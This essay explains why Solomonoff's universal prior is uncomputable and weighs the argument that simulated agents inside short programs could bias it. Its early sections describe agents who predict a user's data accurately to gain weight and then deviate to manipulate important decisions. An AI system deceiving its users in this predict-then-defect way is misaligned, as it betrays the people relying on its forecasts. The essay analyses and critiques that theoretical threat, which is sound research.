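# Why the universal prior cannot be computed, and whether simulated agents could exploit it

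## The universal prior and the argument that simulated agents could bias it

The universal prior is a rule for assigning probabilities to sequences of data. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964 to answer an old question in statistics and philosophy about how much to believe a hypothesis before seeing any evidence. His rule treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the source of the data. It keeps all the programs that agree with the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors*, credits Leonid Levin with fixing a flaw in Solomonoff's version. Many writers call the rule the Solomonoff prior, and its usual symbol is M.

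No program can compute M, but theorists have long used it as an ideal against which to compare the predictors that people can build. In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, argued in a blog post that this ideal has an unexpected weakness. Some programs compute entire worlds, and intelligent beings may live in some of those worlds. If the beings worked out their situation, they would have a motive to bias the predictions of anyone who uses the prior. Mark Xu expanded the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) and added rough numerical estimates. The uncomputability of M raises a difficulty for the argument, because the beings are themselves part of a program, and it is unclear how they could study or steer someone whose predictions no program can reproduce.

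### Machines, programs and the definition of M

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with no limit on memory or running time. It follows a finite list of instructions to read and write symbols on tapes, one cell at a time. The definition of M uses a monotone Turing machine. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) describes this machine as having an input tape and an output tape that each move in one direction only, and a work tape that can move both ways. Because the output tape never moves back, the machine cannot change a bit after printing it. A program here is a string of 0s and 1s on the input tape.

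A universal machine is a Turing machine that can imitate all the others. Every machine T has a code, written ⟨T⟩, which is a string of bits. When the input to the universal machine U starts with ⟨T⟩, U treats the rest of the input exactly as T would. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) writes this as U(⟨T⟩ω) = T(ω) for every input ω. A Python interpreter does something similar on an ordinary computer. The hardware can't run Python code directly, but once the interpreter is in memory, it can run any Python program.

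Now let a fair coin decide every bit on the input tape of U. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output then begins with the string x, as Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, defines it. To turn this into a sum, one has to say which inputs count. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, does so with care. A program p is minimal for x if U prints an output beginning with x after reading no more than p, and if no shorter beginning of p is already enough. "Minimal" therefore does not mean "shortest of all". A program of a thousand bits counts alongside a program of ten bits, so long as the machine needed its last bit. One minimal program for x can never be the opening of another, so no run of coin flips counts twice and the probabilities simply add up:

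$$M(x) = \sum_{p \text{ minimal for } x} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here |p| is the length of p in bits. Coin flips produce a given ten-bit program with probability $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand, and each further bit halves that probability. Shorter programs therefore get more weight without a separate assumption.

Prediction follows by ordinary conditional probability. After the data x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x with a 1 added at the end. A toy case shows how the ratio behaves. Suppose that only three minimal programs print an output beginning with 0101, and that none of them reads any further input. A program of 10 bits prints 01 over and over. A program of 13 bits prints 01011 and goes on from there. Another program of 13 bits prints 0101 and then nothing more. The weights come to

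$$M(0101) = 2^{-10} + 2^{-13} + 2^{-13} = \frac{8 + 1 + 1}{8192} = \frac{10}{8192}$$

The repeating program holds eight tenths of this, so the prediction is 0 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.1.

The two numbers add up to less than one because the missing tenth belongs to the silent program. The real M has the same shortfall. Hutter (1999), in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes that M(x0) + M(x1) is always smaller than M(x), because some programs stop after printing x or run forever without printing anything else. Mathematicians call a function with this kind of shortfall a semimeasure. The shortfall does little harm to prediction. One can rescale the numbers to sum to one, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, point out that the rescaled version predicts just as well. More seriously, the silent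 programs make M impossible to compute, because no general method can tell a program that will never print again from one that is merely slow.

The formula does not depend on running time. A program that prints x within a second and a program that needs $10^{100}$ steps carry the same weight if they have the same length. Xu observes that a longer run may even need a shorter program, since some huge numbers are easier to specify than smaller ones. "Ten to the hundredth" is a short phrase, while a typical sixty-digit number has no description much shorter than its digits. This is important to the argument about simulated agents because evolution, science and the simulation of other worlds all take a long time.

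The universal prior depends on the choice of universal machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Each universal machine therefore has its own universal prior, but any two of these priors can differ only by a bounded factor. If a universal machine U needs a code of c bits to imitate another universal machine, then U's prior gives every string at least $2^{-c}$ times the probability that the other machine's prior gives it. This bound can be loose, since a code of 1,000 bits allows a factor of $2^{1000}$, a number with more than 300 digits.

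The same reasoning applies to any machine T, universal or not. Write $P_T(y)$ for the probability that T, running on coin flips, prints an output beginning with y. Then

$$M(y) \ge 2^{-|\langle T \rangle|}\, P_T(y)$$

This inequality is the main reason theorists admire M. If T is the true source of the data and its code takes 100 bits, M assigns the data at least $2^{-100}$ times their true probability, however long the sequence grows. M's total log loss therefore exceeds T's by at most 100 bits. Chedid derives a bound of this kind for every computable source, which means M can learn any computable pattern. But the inequality has no exceptions, so machines that simulate an inhabited world on their work tapes also receive some weight in M, as good scientific theories do.

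### How simulated agents would go about it

Christiano imagines someone who records a long sequence of bits from a camera, conditions the universal prior on the record, and uses the resulting predictions to make decisions with money at stake. One program that predicts the camera computes the laws of physics, runs the universe forward and outputs what the camera sees. Nothing in the laws of physics picks out the camera, so the program must also specify which planet it is on, which object on that planet it is, and how it turns light into bits. Christiano thinks this takes a fair number of bits. The program would still compress the record better than any existing software, but a different program could be shorter.

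To show what a rival might look like, Xu begins with a joke programming language in which the programmer must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as code, so the shortest way to write almost any long program in the joke language is to type exec with each letter repeated ten times and put ordinary Python in quotation marks. If the joke language had some safety property that Python lacks, nearly all of the shortest programs would lose it because they would run Python code. Xu then considers a user who wants to predict what a certain person will type next. A program could simulate the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning. It could also simulate a different universe, with simpler laws, whose inhabitants have their own reasons to simulate this one. If that is the shortest program that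 gives the right answer, the inhabitants of the other universe can influence the prediction.

The detour is short only if a short program can produce agents. Christiano expects that Turing machines with only two to four internal states can run a physics rich enough for life. He and Xu both use the example of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The rule of the best-known one, Conway's Game of Life, fits in a few lines of code. The program has to describe only the laws and a starting position, not the agents themselves. It then runs long enough for life to evolve, spread and come to control much of its world. The prior doesn't penalize running time, and the long run adds almost nothing to the program's length. Christiano and Xu call the agents that result consequentialists, meaning that they have preferences about what happens. The program that contains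 them is their host program.

The agents study their physics until, perhaps after a billion years, they understand it completely and find that a very short program would generate it. From this, Christiano argues, they can infer that their world's history, and so their own conduct, has noticeable weight in the universal prior M. They do not need to know that anybody is running the program, because M is a mathematical object and their behaviour helps determine its value, just as a number's digits help determine its size.

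Besides simulating a world, a host program needs an output channel, which is a rule for reading bits off the world and printing them. In a cellular automaton, the rule might be to print the state of one particular cell every thousand steps. The agents cannot see which rule their host program uses, because the output never affects their world. They can only list the possible rules, rank them by simplicity, and try to control the places that the simplest rules would read. Xu suggests that agents in the Game of Life might control the region around the cells that were alive at the start, since those cells are easy to specify. Agents can also try to influence many channels at once. As an example from our own world, Xu describes a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there is not. Anyone able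 to move iron to the Moon could control what this program prints, and so control its small contribution to the prior.

The agents face a problem because the simplest channels start printing at the beginning of time, long before anyone exists to control them. By the time the agents arrive, the host program has printed a great deal of noise and has already failed to match the user's data. Xu, following Christiano, replies that programs that predict the data directly have the same problem. A program that predicts a camera must also specify when to start reading, and specifying a late start need not take more bits for the agents' channel than for the camera. This shows that late arrival does not count against the agents in particular, but it leaves open whether the channels they can control can be described as briefly as the camera.

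Once the agents have a channel, they look for users, meaning places in other worlds where someone makes decisions with the universal prior. The agents' output gets a large weight from users whose universal machine gives the agents' world a short program, so the agents concentrate on those users and ignore the rest. Among those users, they favour the ones with the most important decisions. Xu's contrived example is a user deciding which program to write and run next, since the right answer could let the agents write themselves into the user's world.

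The agents then need their host programs to hold a large share of the weight in the user's predictions. Conditioning on data removes every program that has printed a wrong bit, so the agents print exactly what the user will observe until enough other programs have been removed. Suppose their host programs come to hold a share s of M(x), where x is all the user's data to date. If these programs all print a 1 next, the user's probability for a 1 is at least s, whatever is true in the user's world. The agents can therefore choose a moment to print what serves them instead of what is accurate. They lose their weight if the user then observes the opposite, but the user may already have acted. Christiano supposes that some agents would keep predicting honestly forever and that most would have an agenda.

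A natural objection is that a program that predicts well and then deviates must be longer than one that only predicts well, because the deviation takes extra code. Xu answers that the host program contains no instruction to deviate. It contains laws of physics and a channel, and the agents themselves come up with the plan to predict first and deviate later, so the plan adds nothing to the program's length. This answer is sound for programs that produce such agents, but it does not show that such a program is shorter than one that only predicts well. Christiano has a separate argument for that.

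Let q be the distribution over sequences that reach users just as they face important decisions, with each sequence weighted by its importance. Suppose the agents draw a sequence from q at random and print it. If a predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, no predictor can do better than q, averaged over those same users. So the agents' share of the prior should tend to grow, on average, as users feed in more data. A program that outputs one camera's data without the agents' involvement needs bits to specify that camera among all the places in its universe. The agents only need enough bits to specify one important decision among the important decisions, which are far fewer. If one place in a quadrillion matters, they save about 50 bits. Christiano calls this saving the anthropic update. The average covers only important decisions, and the argument assumes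 without proof that the agents can find out what q is.

### Xu's estimates

The size of the agents' share would depend on lengths that nobody has measured. Xu tries to estimate them, but qualifies the central figures with phrases such as "I do not know" and "I am not sure".

To estimate the length of a program that simulates a world with agents, Xu starts with Game of Life programs from code golf, where people compete to write the shortest possible program. These take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. He uses the smallest because he expects the agents to target users whose machine suits them. He adds 8 bytes for a starting position on an 8-by-8 grid and 2 bytes for the output channel, which makes about 16 bytes, and widens this to a range of 10 to 1,000. The 8 bytes are his boldest assumption, because his reference points are a 10-cell pattern that grows forever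 and a 12-cell pattern that copies itself in a related automaton, and neither is close to an intelligent being.

| Quantity | Xu's guess | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| Program for a world with agents and an output channel | 10 to 1,000 bytes | 80 to 8,000 |
| Data on which a user conditions before an important decision | at least a million bytes | at least 8 million |
| Users whose universal machine favours a given world | one in a million to one in a billion | about 20 to 30 |
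| Decisions important enough to be worth influencing | one in 1,000 | about 10 |

The upper two rows measure lengths, and the lower two measure how much the agents gain by being selective. If only one user in a million runs a machine that favours their world, the agents can ignore all the others and put a million times as much weight on the sequences that this user might see. A factor of a million is about 20 bits, since $2^{20}$ is just over a million, and a factor of a billion is about 30. Selecting the important decisions adds another 10 bits, for a total of 30 to 40. Christiano's post also uses one in a million and one in a billion for a different quantity, the share of the prior that he thinks agents might hold at the start, excluding programs that do nothing interesting. In that case, the 20 to 30 bits are a disadvantage that the agents have to overcome.

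Xu compares the thousand bytes in the first row with the million bytes in the second. He reasons that any program that fits the user's data must be at least a million bytes long, so a world with agents uses up a tiny part of the available length, and the rest can specify details that make the agents more likely to care about this user. The step from data to programs is doubtful, because a million bytes of observations need a million-byte program only if no program can compress them, and most records of the real world compress well. Xu himself admits to "some cart-horse issues" here. If the honest program took ten thousand bytes, a world at the upper end of his range would use up a tenth of the available length instead of a thousandth. If it took only about a thousand bytes, such a world would leave no room for the extra details.

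He does not need the estimates to hold for most worlds. As he says, the argument is closer to a claim that something exists than to a claim about every case, so one simple world whose agents want to influence this user would be enough. He responds similarly to the objection that agents with opposite aims would cancel each other out. A world's weight halves with each extra bit in its description, so the simplest world whose agents are interested may well outweigh all the others together. If a hundred such worlds had equal weight, the agents in each could act with a probability of one per cent and otherwise not interfere.

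### Searching, simulating and influencing

Christiano describes the agents' dealings with users in a single passage, which nostalgebraist (2024) quotes and questions in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The agents search other universes for spots where someone relies on the prior. They pick one at random, favoring the more important ones, and print the bits they expect a user there to observe, which in Christiano's words "is likely to involve running actual simulations". These three tasks differ greatly in difficulty, and the uncomputability of M affects some more than others.

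To search, the agents must find out which worlds contain users of the universal prior, which universal machine each user has adopted, and which decisions depend on the predictions. They might learn some of this through general reasoning, as a historian can say that most trading societies invent some form of credit without listing the societies. But the agents must end up with specific targets, or at least a specific distribution over targets.

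Simulating a particular user means working out, bit by bit, what the user has observed and will observe, and what the user would do if the next prediction were different. The agents have to reproduce the user's data exactly, because after one wrong bit their host program no longer counts toward the user's predictions. They also have to foresee the effect of their intervention, which depends on the user's other predictions, and those come from the prior itself. This dependence is the basis of nostalgebraist's objection that a being inside a program cannot calculate the prior, and so cannot strictly simulate anyone who uses it.

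Influencing M means changing its value, which agents can do without understanding it. Every bit that their host program prints enters the sum that defines the prior, whether or not they have heard of Solomonoff, and even though the sum is uncomputable. But they cannot direct this influence at a chosen decision without also completing the other two tasks. Agents who have not searched have no target, and agents who cannot simulate their target will almost certainly print a wrong bit long before the decision they hoped to affect.

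## Why no program can compute the universal prior

M is a sum over programs, so computing it requires knowing which programs print the data and what each prints next. But a program may print all the data and then run for a billion steps without printing another bit. It might print a 1 or a 0 on its next step, or never print again. If the program is short, its weight in the sum is too large to ignore.

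Take a toy case in which three programs have printed the data x, and none of them reads any more input. One program has 2 bits and a weight of 1/4, and it is still running. Two programs have 3 bits and a weight of 1/8 each. One of these has gone on to print a 1, and the other a 0. In the rescaled version of M, where the probabilities of 1 and 0 add up to one, the prediction depends on what the 2-bit program will do:

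| The 2-bit program | Weight behind 1 | Weight behind 0 | Probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| prints a 1 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 0.75 |
| prints a 0 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 0.25 |
| never prints again | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0.5 |

(Without rescaling, the last row would give each bit a probability of 0.25 and leave the remaining 0.5 unassigned.) Once the program prints, we know which of the first two rows applies. If the last row applies, running the program never shows this, because no event marks the point after which it will print nothing more.

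### The halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. If such a program, H, existed, one could write another program, D, that reads the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, D loops forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. Running D on its own text then leads to a contradiction in either case. If D stops, H must have output yes, which would have made D loop. If D loops, H must have output no, which would have made D stop. Therefore H cannot exist.

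No method can always tell whether a program will print another bit, either. For any program p, one can write a second program that prints x, then runs p, and prints a 1 if p ever stops. A method that could tell whether the second program prints another bit after x could therefore tell whether p stops, and Turing proved that no method can do this for every p.

We learn little about whether a program will ever print by waiting for it to do so, as two programs of similar length show. One searches for positive whole numbers that satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ with n greater than 2, and prints a 1 if it finds any. It will never print, but nobody could be sure of that until Andrew Wiles published his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, more than 350 years after Fermat made the claim. The other program searches for four positive fifth powers that add up to a fifth power, and also prints a 1 if it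 finds any. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that there are none, but a computer search in 1966 found that $27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5$. The second program will therefore print, though it looks just like the first until it reaches those numbers.

There is also no general way to compute how long to wait for a program to stop. Suppose a computable formula gave, for each n, a number of steps within which every n-bit program that ever stops would do so. Running each program for that many steps would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So for every computable formula, some programs run for more steps than it gives and still stop.

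Ord and Kieu (2003) note in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* that the contradiction in Turing's argument arises only when a type of machine has to answer questions about machines of its own type. A hypothetical device more powerful than any Turing machine could answer every halting question about Turing machines without contradiction. Theorists call such a device a halting oracle and use it to measure how far a problem lies beyond the reach of ordinary programs.

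The argument so far rules out computing M by determining what each program does and adding up the weights. It does not rule out a shortcut that finds the total without checking each program, just as one can sometimes find the sum of a series without adding its terms. Ruling out every shortcut requires an argument about predictors in general.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam published that argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, sets out the two conditions Putnam thought such rules should meet. First, if the data follow a computable pattern, the probability of the pattern's next item must at some point rise above one half and stay there. Second, it must be possible at any stage to compute how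 many more confirming observations would bring the probability above one half. Later writers usually replace the second condition with the simpler and somewhat stronger requirement that a program can compute the predictor's probabilities.

Carnap objected that the first condition was too broad. Putnam's example of a pattern was a sequence in which the prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. Putnam held that scientists' existing methods could establish such a law if it were true, so a formal account of those methods must be able to as well.

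The two conditions are incompatible. Putnam's own proof was rather involved, but *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a version that takes a few lines. Given any computable predictor, we calculate its probabilities for the first bit and write down a bit to which it gives at most one half. Such a bit always exists, because the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to one. We then give the predictor this bit as data, choose the second bit in the same way, and continue forever. Because the predictor is computable, this procedure is computable too, so the resulting sequence is a computable pattern. Yet the predictor never gives the next bit of this pattern a probability above one half.

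A program may be unable to tell whether a probability with infinitely many digits is exactly one half. But it can calculate enough digits to find a bit with a probability below 0.51, and a predictor that never gives the actual next bit a probability above 0.51 has still failed to learn the pattern.

Laplace's rule of succession is a good example of a predictor that the procedure can defeat. The rule assigns the next bit a probability of (ones + 1)/(bits + 2) of being 1, where "ones" is the number of 1s so far and "bits" is the length of the data. When the rule gives both bits a probability of one half, the procedure chooses 1.

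| Data so far | Rule's probability of a 1 | Bit chosen | Probability the rule gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The sequence is 101010..., which has an obvious pattern. After a million bits, Laplace's rule still gives a probability of exactly one half that the next bit is 1, because it counts the 1s without regard to their order.

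This fault is easy to fix by keeping separate counts for the bits that follow a 1 and the bits that follow a 0, and applying Laplace's formula to each. The new rule soon learns 101010..., since a 1 is always followed by a 0 and a 0 by a 1. But the same procedure, run against the new rule, produces 110 and then 1100 repeated forever, and the new rule never gives the next bit of this sequence a probability above one half. A rule that used the last two bits would learn this sequence but fail on some other one.

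*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows that the sequence on which a predictor fails is never much more complex than the predictor. The program that generates the sequence is the predictor plus a fixed routine that chooses the bit the predictor disfavours, so it is only a constant longer than the predictor. A short predictor therefore fails on a sequence that has a short program, and M gives such sequences the most weight.

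M learns every computable sequence, so by Putnam's argument it cannot be computable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* contains a direct proof along the same lines. Suppose that a program could compute M and that we run the procedure against M's predictions. Each bit of the resulting sequence at least halves the probability that M assigns to the sequence so far, so after t bits that probability is at most $2^{-t}$. But if M is computable, some program of fixed length, say 1,000 bits, generates the sequence, so M assigns every beginning of it a probability of at least $2^{-1000}$. After 1,001 bits, the probability would have to be at most $2^{-1001}$ and at least $2^{-1000}$, which is impossible. The proof does not depend on how the program computes M, so it excludes the shortcuts that the halting problem left open.

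Putnam believed that the fault lay in Carnap's use of probabilities and that working scientists avoid it. His alternative was to list hypotheses as people propose them and always predict with the first one on the list that agrees with the data. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, this method will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg, building on earlier criticism by Kevin Kelly and others, replies that the method's success depends on the list. No program can produce a list that contains every computable hypothesis and nothing else. If the list counts as part of the method, the method is uncomputable or misses some patterns, like Carnap's. If the list comes from outside the method, through scientific intuition, then a predictor that uses probabilities could draw on the same intuition. This seems right, since the procedure in Putnam's proof works against any computable rule for predicting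 from past data, whether or not the rule uses probabilities, and so no computable predictor is reliable on every computable sequence.

### Levin's semimeasures

That reliability requires giving up some computability, and the amount matters. The most direct way to build a reliable predictor is to average over all computable probability measures, giving each a positive weight. A probability measure here is a rule whose probabilities for x0 and x1 always add up to exactly its probability for x. Solomonoff described an average of this kind in 1964 and noted that it was not computable.

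One obstacle is that no program can list the computable measures. The reason is easiest to see with functions on whole numbers. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions f₀, f₁, f₂, … that always return an answer. Define g(n) as fₙ(n) + 1. This function is computable and always returns an answer, so it should be on the list, but it differs from each fₙ at input n.

The contradiction disappears if the list may include programs that sometimes run forever without returning an answer. If g is function number 7 on this longer list, then g(7) would have to equal g(7) + 1, which only means that g never returns an answer at 7. The longer list is easy to make because it contains all programs, so nobody has to check which ones always finish.

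Leonid Levin, then a student of Andrei Kolmogorov, carried this idea over to probabilities around 1970. He allowed every monotone machine, including those that at some point stop printing. With coin flips as input, such a machine generates a semimeasure, and semimeasures of this kind have a weaker form of computability, which theorists call lower semicomputability. A function ν is lower semicomputable if there is a program that takes x and a stage number s, returns an estimate f(x, s), and satisfies

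$$f(x, s) \le f(x, s+1) \quad \text{and} \quad \lim_{s \to \infty} f(x, s) = \nu(x).$$

The estimates never fall and approach the true value, but there may be no way to know how far they still have to rise. M has this property because one can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each program's weight to the estimate for x once it has printed x.

The class of lower semicomputable semimeasures contains a universal member. A program can list all monotone machines, and so can list the semimeasures they generate. M is a weighted sum of all the semimeasures on this list and is itself on the list. Theorists already knew that the priors defined by universal machines and the weighted sums of all lower semicomputable semimeasures agree up to a constant factor. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, proves that they are exactly the same set of functions,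 apart from the value at the empty string.

Putnam's procedure does not work directly on M's estimates, because it requires establishing that a probability is at most one half. Estimates that only rise can show that M(x) is greater than some number, but never that it will stay below a given number. This obstacle depends on M's probabilities for all strings of a given length adding up to less than one. If they added up to exactly one, the rising estimates for all the other strings would yield falling upper limits for M(x). The upper and lower limits would converge on M(x), so a program could compute it to any precision and Putnam's argument would apply. A universal prior that a program can approach from below must therefore leave some probability unassigned.

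Leon Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, likens the unassigned probability to the possibility that the universe might end at any moment. Sterkenburg doubts this reading because, if any prediction problem can be written as a sequence of bits, the bits could also encode the end of the universe. He regards the semimeasure as mainly a formal device for obtaining a universal member, which seems the safer description on the mathematics alone.

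### What Levin's move does not gain

Predicting the next bit requires the conditional probability M(x1)/M(x), and the ratio of two estimates that never fall can still move in either direction. At an earlier moment in the toy case, both 3-bit programs had printed x and their next bits, but the 2-bit program had not yet finished printing x. The estimate of M(x) was then 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4 and the estimate of M(x1) was 1/8, so the ratio was 0.5. When the 2-bit program finishes printing x, the estimate of M(x) rises to 1/2 and the ratio drops to 0.25. If the program then prints a 1, the estimate of M(x1) rises to 3/8 and the ratio rises to 0.75.

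Leike and Hutter proved that no program can approximate M's predictions with estimates that only rise, and Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof. Suppose such a program exists. A second program can then use it to build a sequence. It checks the estimates for another 1 after longer and longer rows of 1s until one exceeds one half, which must happen because M learns the sequence that consists only of 1s. It then writes a 0, adds more 1s until an estimate again exceeds one half, writes another 0, and repeats this forever. Every search succeeds, so the whole sequence is computable. But M gives a 1 more than half the probability just before each of infinitely many 0s, so it never learns the sequence, which contradicts its reliability. Rising estimates are enough for this proof because it only needs to detect when a probability exceeds one half.

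M's predictions are therefore only limit-computable. A program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value, but they may rise and fall before then, and there is no signal when they have settled. Accepting all limit-computable predictors as legitimate and looking for the best among them would not help, because with a halting oracle, Putnam's original procedure can take any such predictor and produce a limit-computable sequence that the predictor fails to learn. Sterkenburg notes that versions of the two proofs apply at every higher level of computability.

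His most practical objection is that anyone who wants to act on a prediction has to stop the calculation at some point and use the current estimate. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the estimates and the rule together form a computable predictor, and there is a computable sequence that it never learns. If no computable rule decides, the person has no method that a machine could follow. Calling M "nearly computable" therefore doesn't answer Putnam's argument when someone has to act on a prediction.

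Sterkenburg also asks why anyone who accepts an uncomputable ideal should prefer M to the average over all computable measures. That average is just as reliable on computable sequences, and its probabilities add up to one. Defenders could say that M strikes the best balance between reliability and computability. He answers that one could equally well say it fails on both counts, since it is not computable and it covers a class of semimeasures that nobody would have chosen for its own sake. He concludes that there can be no universal method of prediction. His argument is strong against the claim that M is a method, but weaker against using M as a mathematical object, where it is a real advantage that a program can produce estimates that rise toward M's values. No program can do this for the average over computable measures, because any probability measure that a program can approach from below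 is computable, and this average is not.

### Degrees of uncomputability

Leike and Hutter (2015) write in *On the Computability of AIXI* that "not all incomputabilities are equal". They compare them using the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems by the kind of search that would answer them. For M, the basic problem is deciding whether M(x) is greater than a given fraction q.

A program can answer every yes-or-no question at level $\Delta_1$ and stop. At $\Sigma_1$, a program can confirm every yes but may run forever when the answer is no, and $\Pi_1$ is the reverse. At $\Delta_2$, a program can give a provisional answer and revise it finitely many times, but has no way to determine which answer is final. This is the level of limit-computable functions, and the highest that an ordinary Turing machine can approach. $\Pi_2$ contains questions of the form "is there, for every number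 n, some k that passes a certain test?". Each level up corresponds to a machine with a halting oracle for the level below.

| Quantity | Level | Can estimates that only rise approach it? | Can any program's estimates approach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M(x) | $\Sigma_1$ but not $\Delta_1$ | yes | yes |
| The prediction M(x1)/M(x) | $\Delta_2$ but neither $\Sigma_1$ nor $\Pi_1$ | no | yes |
| M rescaled to add up to one | $\Delta_2$ but neither $\Sigma_1$ nor $\Pi_1$ | no | yes |
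| M without the programs that eventually fall silent | $\Pi_2$ but not $\Delta_2$ | no | no |

As the last row shows, excluding the silent programs does not make M simpler, even though they seem to cause the trouble. To exclude them, one has to know which programs go on printing forever. This takes more than one halting question per program, since a program prints forever only if it prints a second bit, a third bit, and so on without end. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* proves the negative result for a specially built universal machine. Some of this machine's short programs print an extra 0 each time they pass another of infinitely many tests, so the value of the prior reveals which of them pass every test. The paper does not claim the result for every universal machine.

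Decisions can be harder to compute than predictions. AIXI is a theoretical agent that chooses its actions to maximise its expected reward under a version of the universal prior. Leike and Hutter show that it is not limit-computable. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same expected reward. Either action would do, but a program that keeps revising its estimates of the two rewards cannot distinguish an exact tie from a very small difference, so its choice may never settle. The other reason is that the original definition of AIXI's long-run reward counts only futures in which the observations never end, which brings back the problem of identifying programs that print forever. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best, and whose long-run reward is defined step by step, avoids both problems and is limit-computable. Leike and Hutter think that any useful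 ideal must be at least limit-computable, since otherwise no amount of computing could approach it.

### Uncomputable and very slow

There is no upper limit on the number of steps a prediction from M may require. People often describe M as needing infinite computing power, which obscures this by making it sound like an extreme case of a slow calculation, such as perfect chess. A program could play chess perfectly by examining every possible continuation of the game. No real computer could finish, but the number of steps is finite and one can state an upper limit in advance. With M, a computer that is a billion times faster gets through a billion times as many steps and still cannot determine whether the programs that have not yet printed ever will. Legg makes this point by allowing his predictors unlimited time, memory and data and showing that they still fail.

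Uncomputability is a property of the function M, not of a single value to a fixed precision. For any particular x, some program prints the first ten decimal places of M(x), because some string of ten digits is correct and a program can contain it. But no single program can find the right digits for every x.

Legg's paper shows how compact the missing information can be. Suppose one wants to predict every sequence that a program of at most n bits can generate. Let h be the number of these programs that print forever, which takes only a little more than n bits to store. A predictor with h built in can run all the programs side by side. To predict the next bit, it waits until h of them have printed that many bits. Some of those h programs may later stop printing, but there are only finitely many of these, so eventually only the programs that print forever remain. From then on, the predictor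 picks one that agrees with the data and makes no more mistakes.

A similar hint would settle the toy case. If the user were told that exactly two of the three programs will print another bit, they could stop waiting at once, because two already have, and the probability of a 1 would be 0.5. If the number were three, the user would know that the 2-bit program will eventually print another bit.

But no program can calculate h from n. If one could, the predictor would not need h built in, only n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. Legg proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a length of about n bits or more, even with unlimited running time. For large n, a predictor of roughly log₂ n bits is far too short. Limiting running time does not avoid the problem either. Reversing a predicted bit takes almost no computation, so a fast predictor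 fails on a sequence that a program can generate almost as fast.

Simulated agents have unlimited time, which lets them finish a slow computation but not compute something uncomputable. Their host program carries out all their calculations as part of simulating them. Since no program can compute M, they cannot compute it either, however advanced their science and however long their world lasts. Nostalgebraist's objection is correct on this point. A user of the exact prior must have access to something that no Turing machine can reproduce, such as a halting oracle, and no host program can run a complete, step-by-step simulation of such a device.

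## What a program can still do with the universal prior

No program can compute M, but a program can compute estimates that rise toward M(x), draw random strings distributed exactly according to M, or calculate a version of M that leaves out long and slow programs. People who say they use or approximate the universal prior may mean any of these three, which differ in how useful they are for making predictions from recorded data.

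### Adding up weights from below

A program can approximate M(x) from below in stages. At stage s, it runs the universal machine for s steps on every input of up to s bits. It adds up the weights of the inputs that it finds to be minimal for x, then moves on to stage s + 1. The stages are necessary because a program that tried the inputs one after another would get stuck on the first one that runs forever. They also make progress slow, since at stage 50 the program has to run about two quadrillion inputs for only fifty steps each.

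Since M is lower semicomputable, the sum never falls and tends to M(x), but the user doesn't know how far it still has to rise.

Archimedes knew how large his error could be when he calculated π. He drew one 96-sided polygon inside a circle and another outside it. He used the inner polygon to show that π is more than 3 10/71 and the outer one to show that it is less than 3 1/7. Adding sides brings the two bounds closer together, and one can stop when they are close enough. In his 2003 paper, Hutter calls a function estimable if one program can approach its value from below and another from above in this way. To estimate the function's value at x within a given margin of error, one runs the two programs side by side until their results differ by less than the margin.

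M is not estimable. The rising sum corresponds to Archimedes' inner polygon, and the only outer limit available is a loose one. If the machine has printed a bit that conflicts with x, the input that made it do so can never count toward M(x). At any stage, M(x) is therefore at least the weight of the inputs that have printed x, and at most one minus the weight of the inputs that have printed something else. With invented numbers for a short string x, the limits might develop like this:

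| Steps allowed | Weight that has printed x | Weight that has printed something else | Range for M(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a thousand | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| a million | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| a billion | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.13 to 0.28 |

Suppose that on the remaining 0.15 of the inputs the machine never prints enough to agree or conflict with x. Then M(x) is exactly 0.13, but the range will never get narrower, and the user has no way to find out that 0.13 is the exact value.

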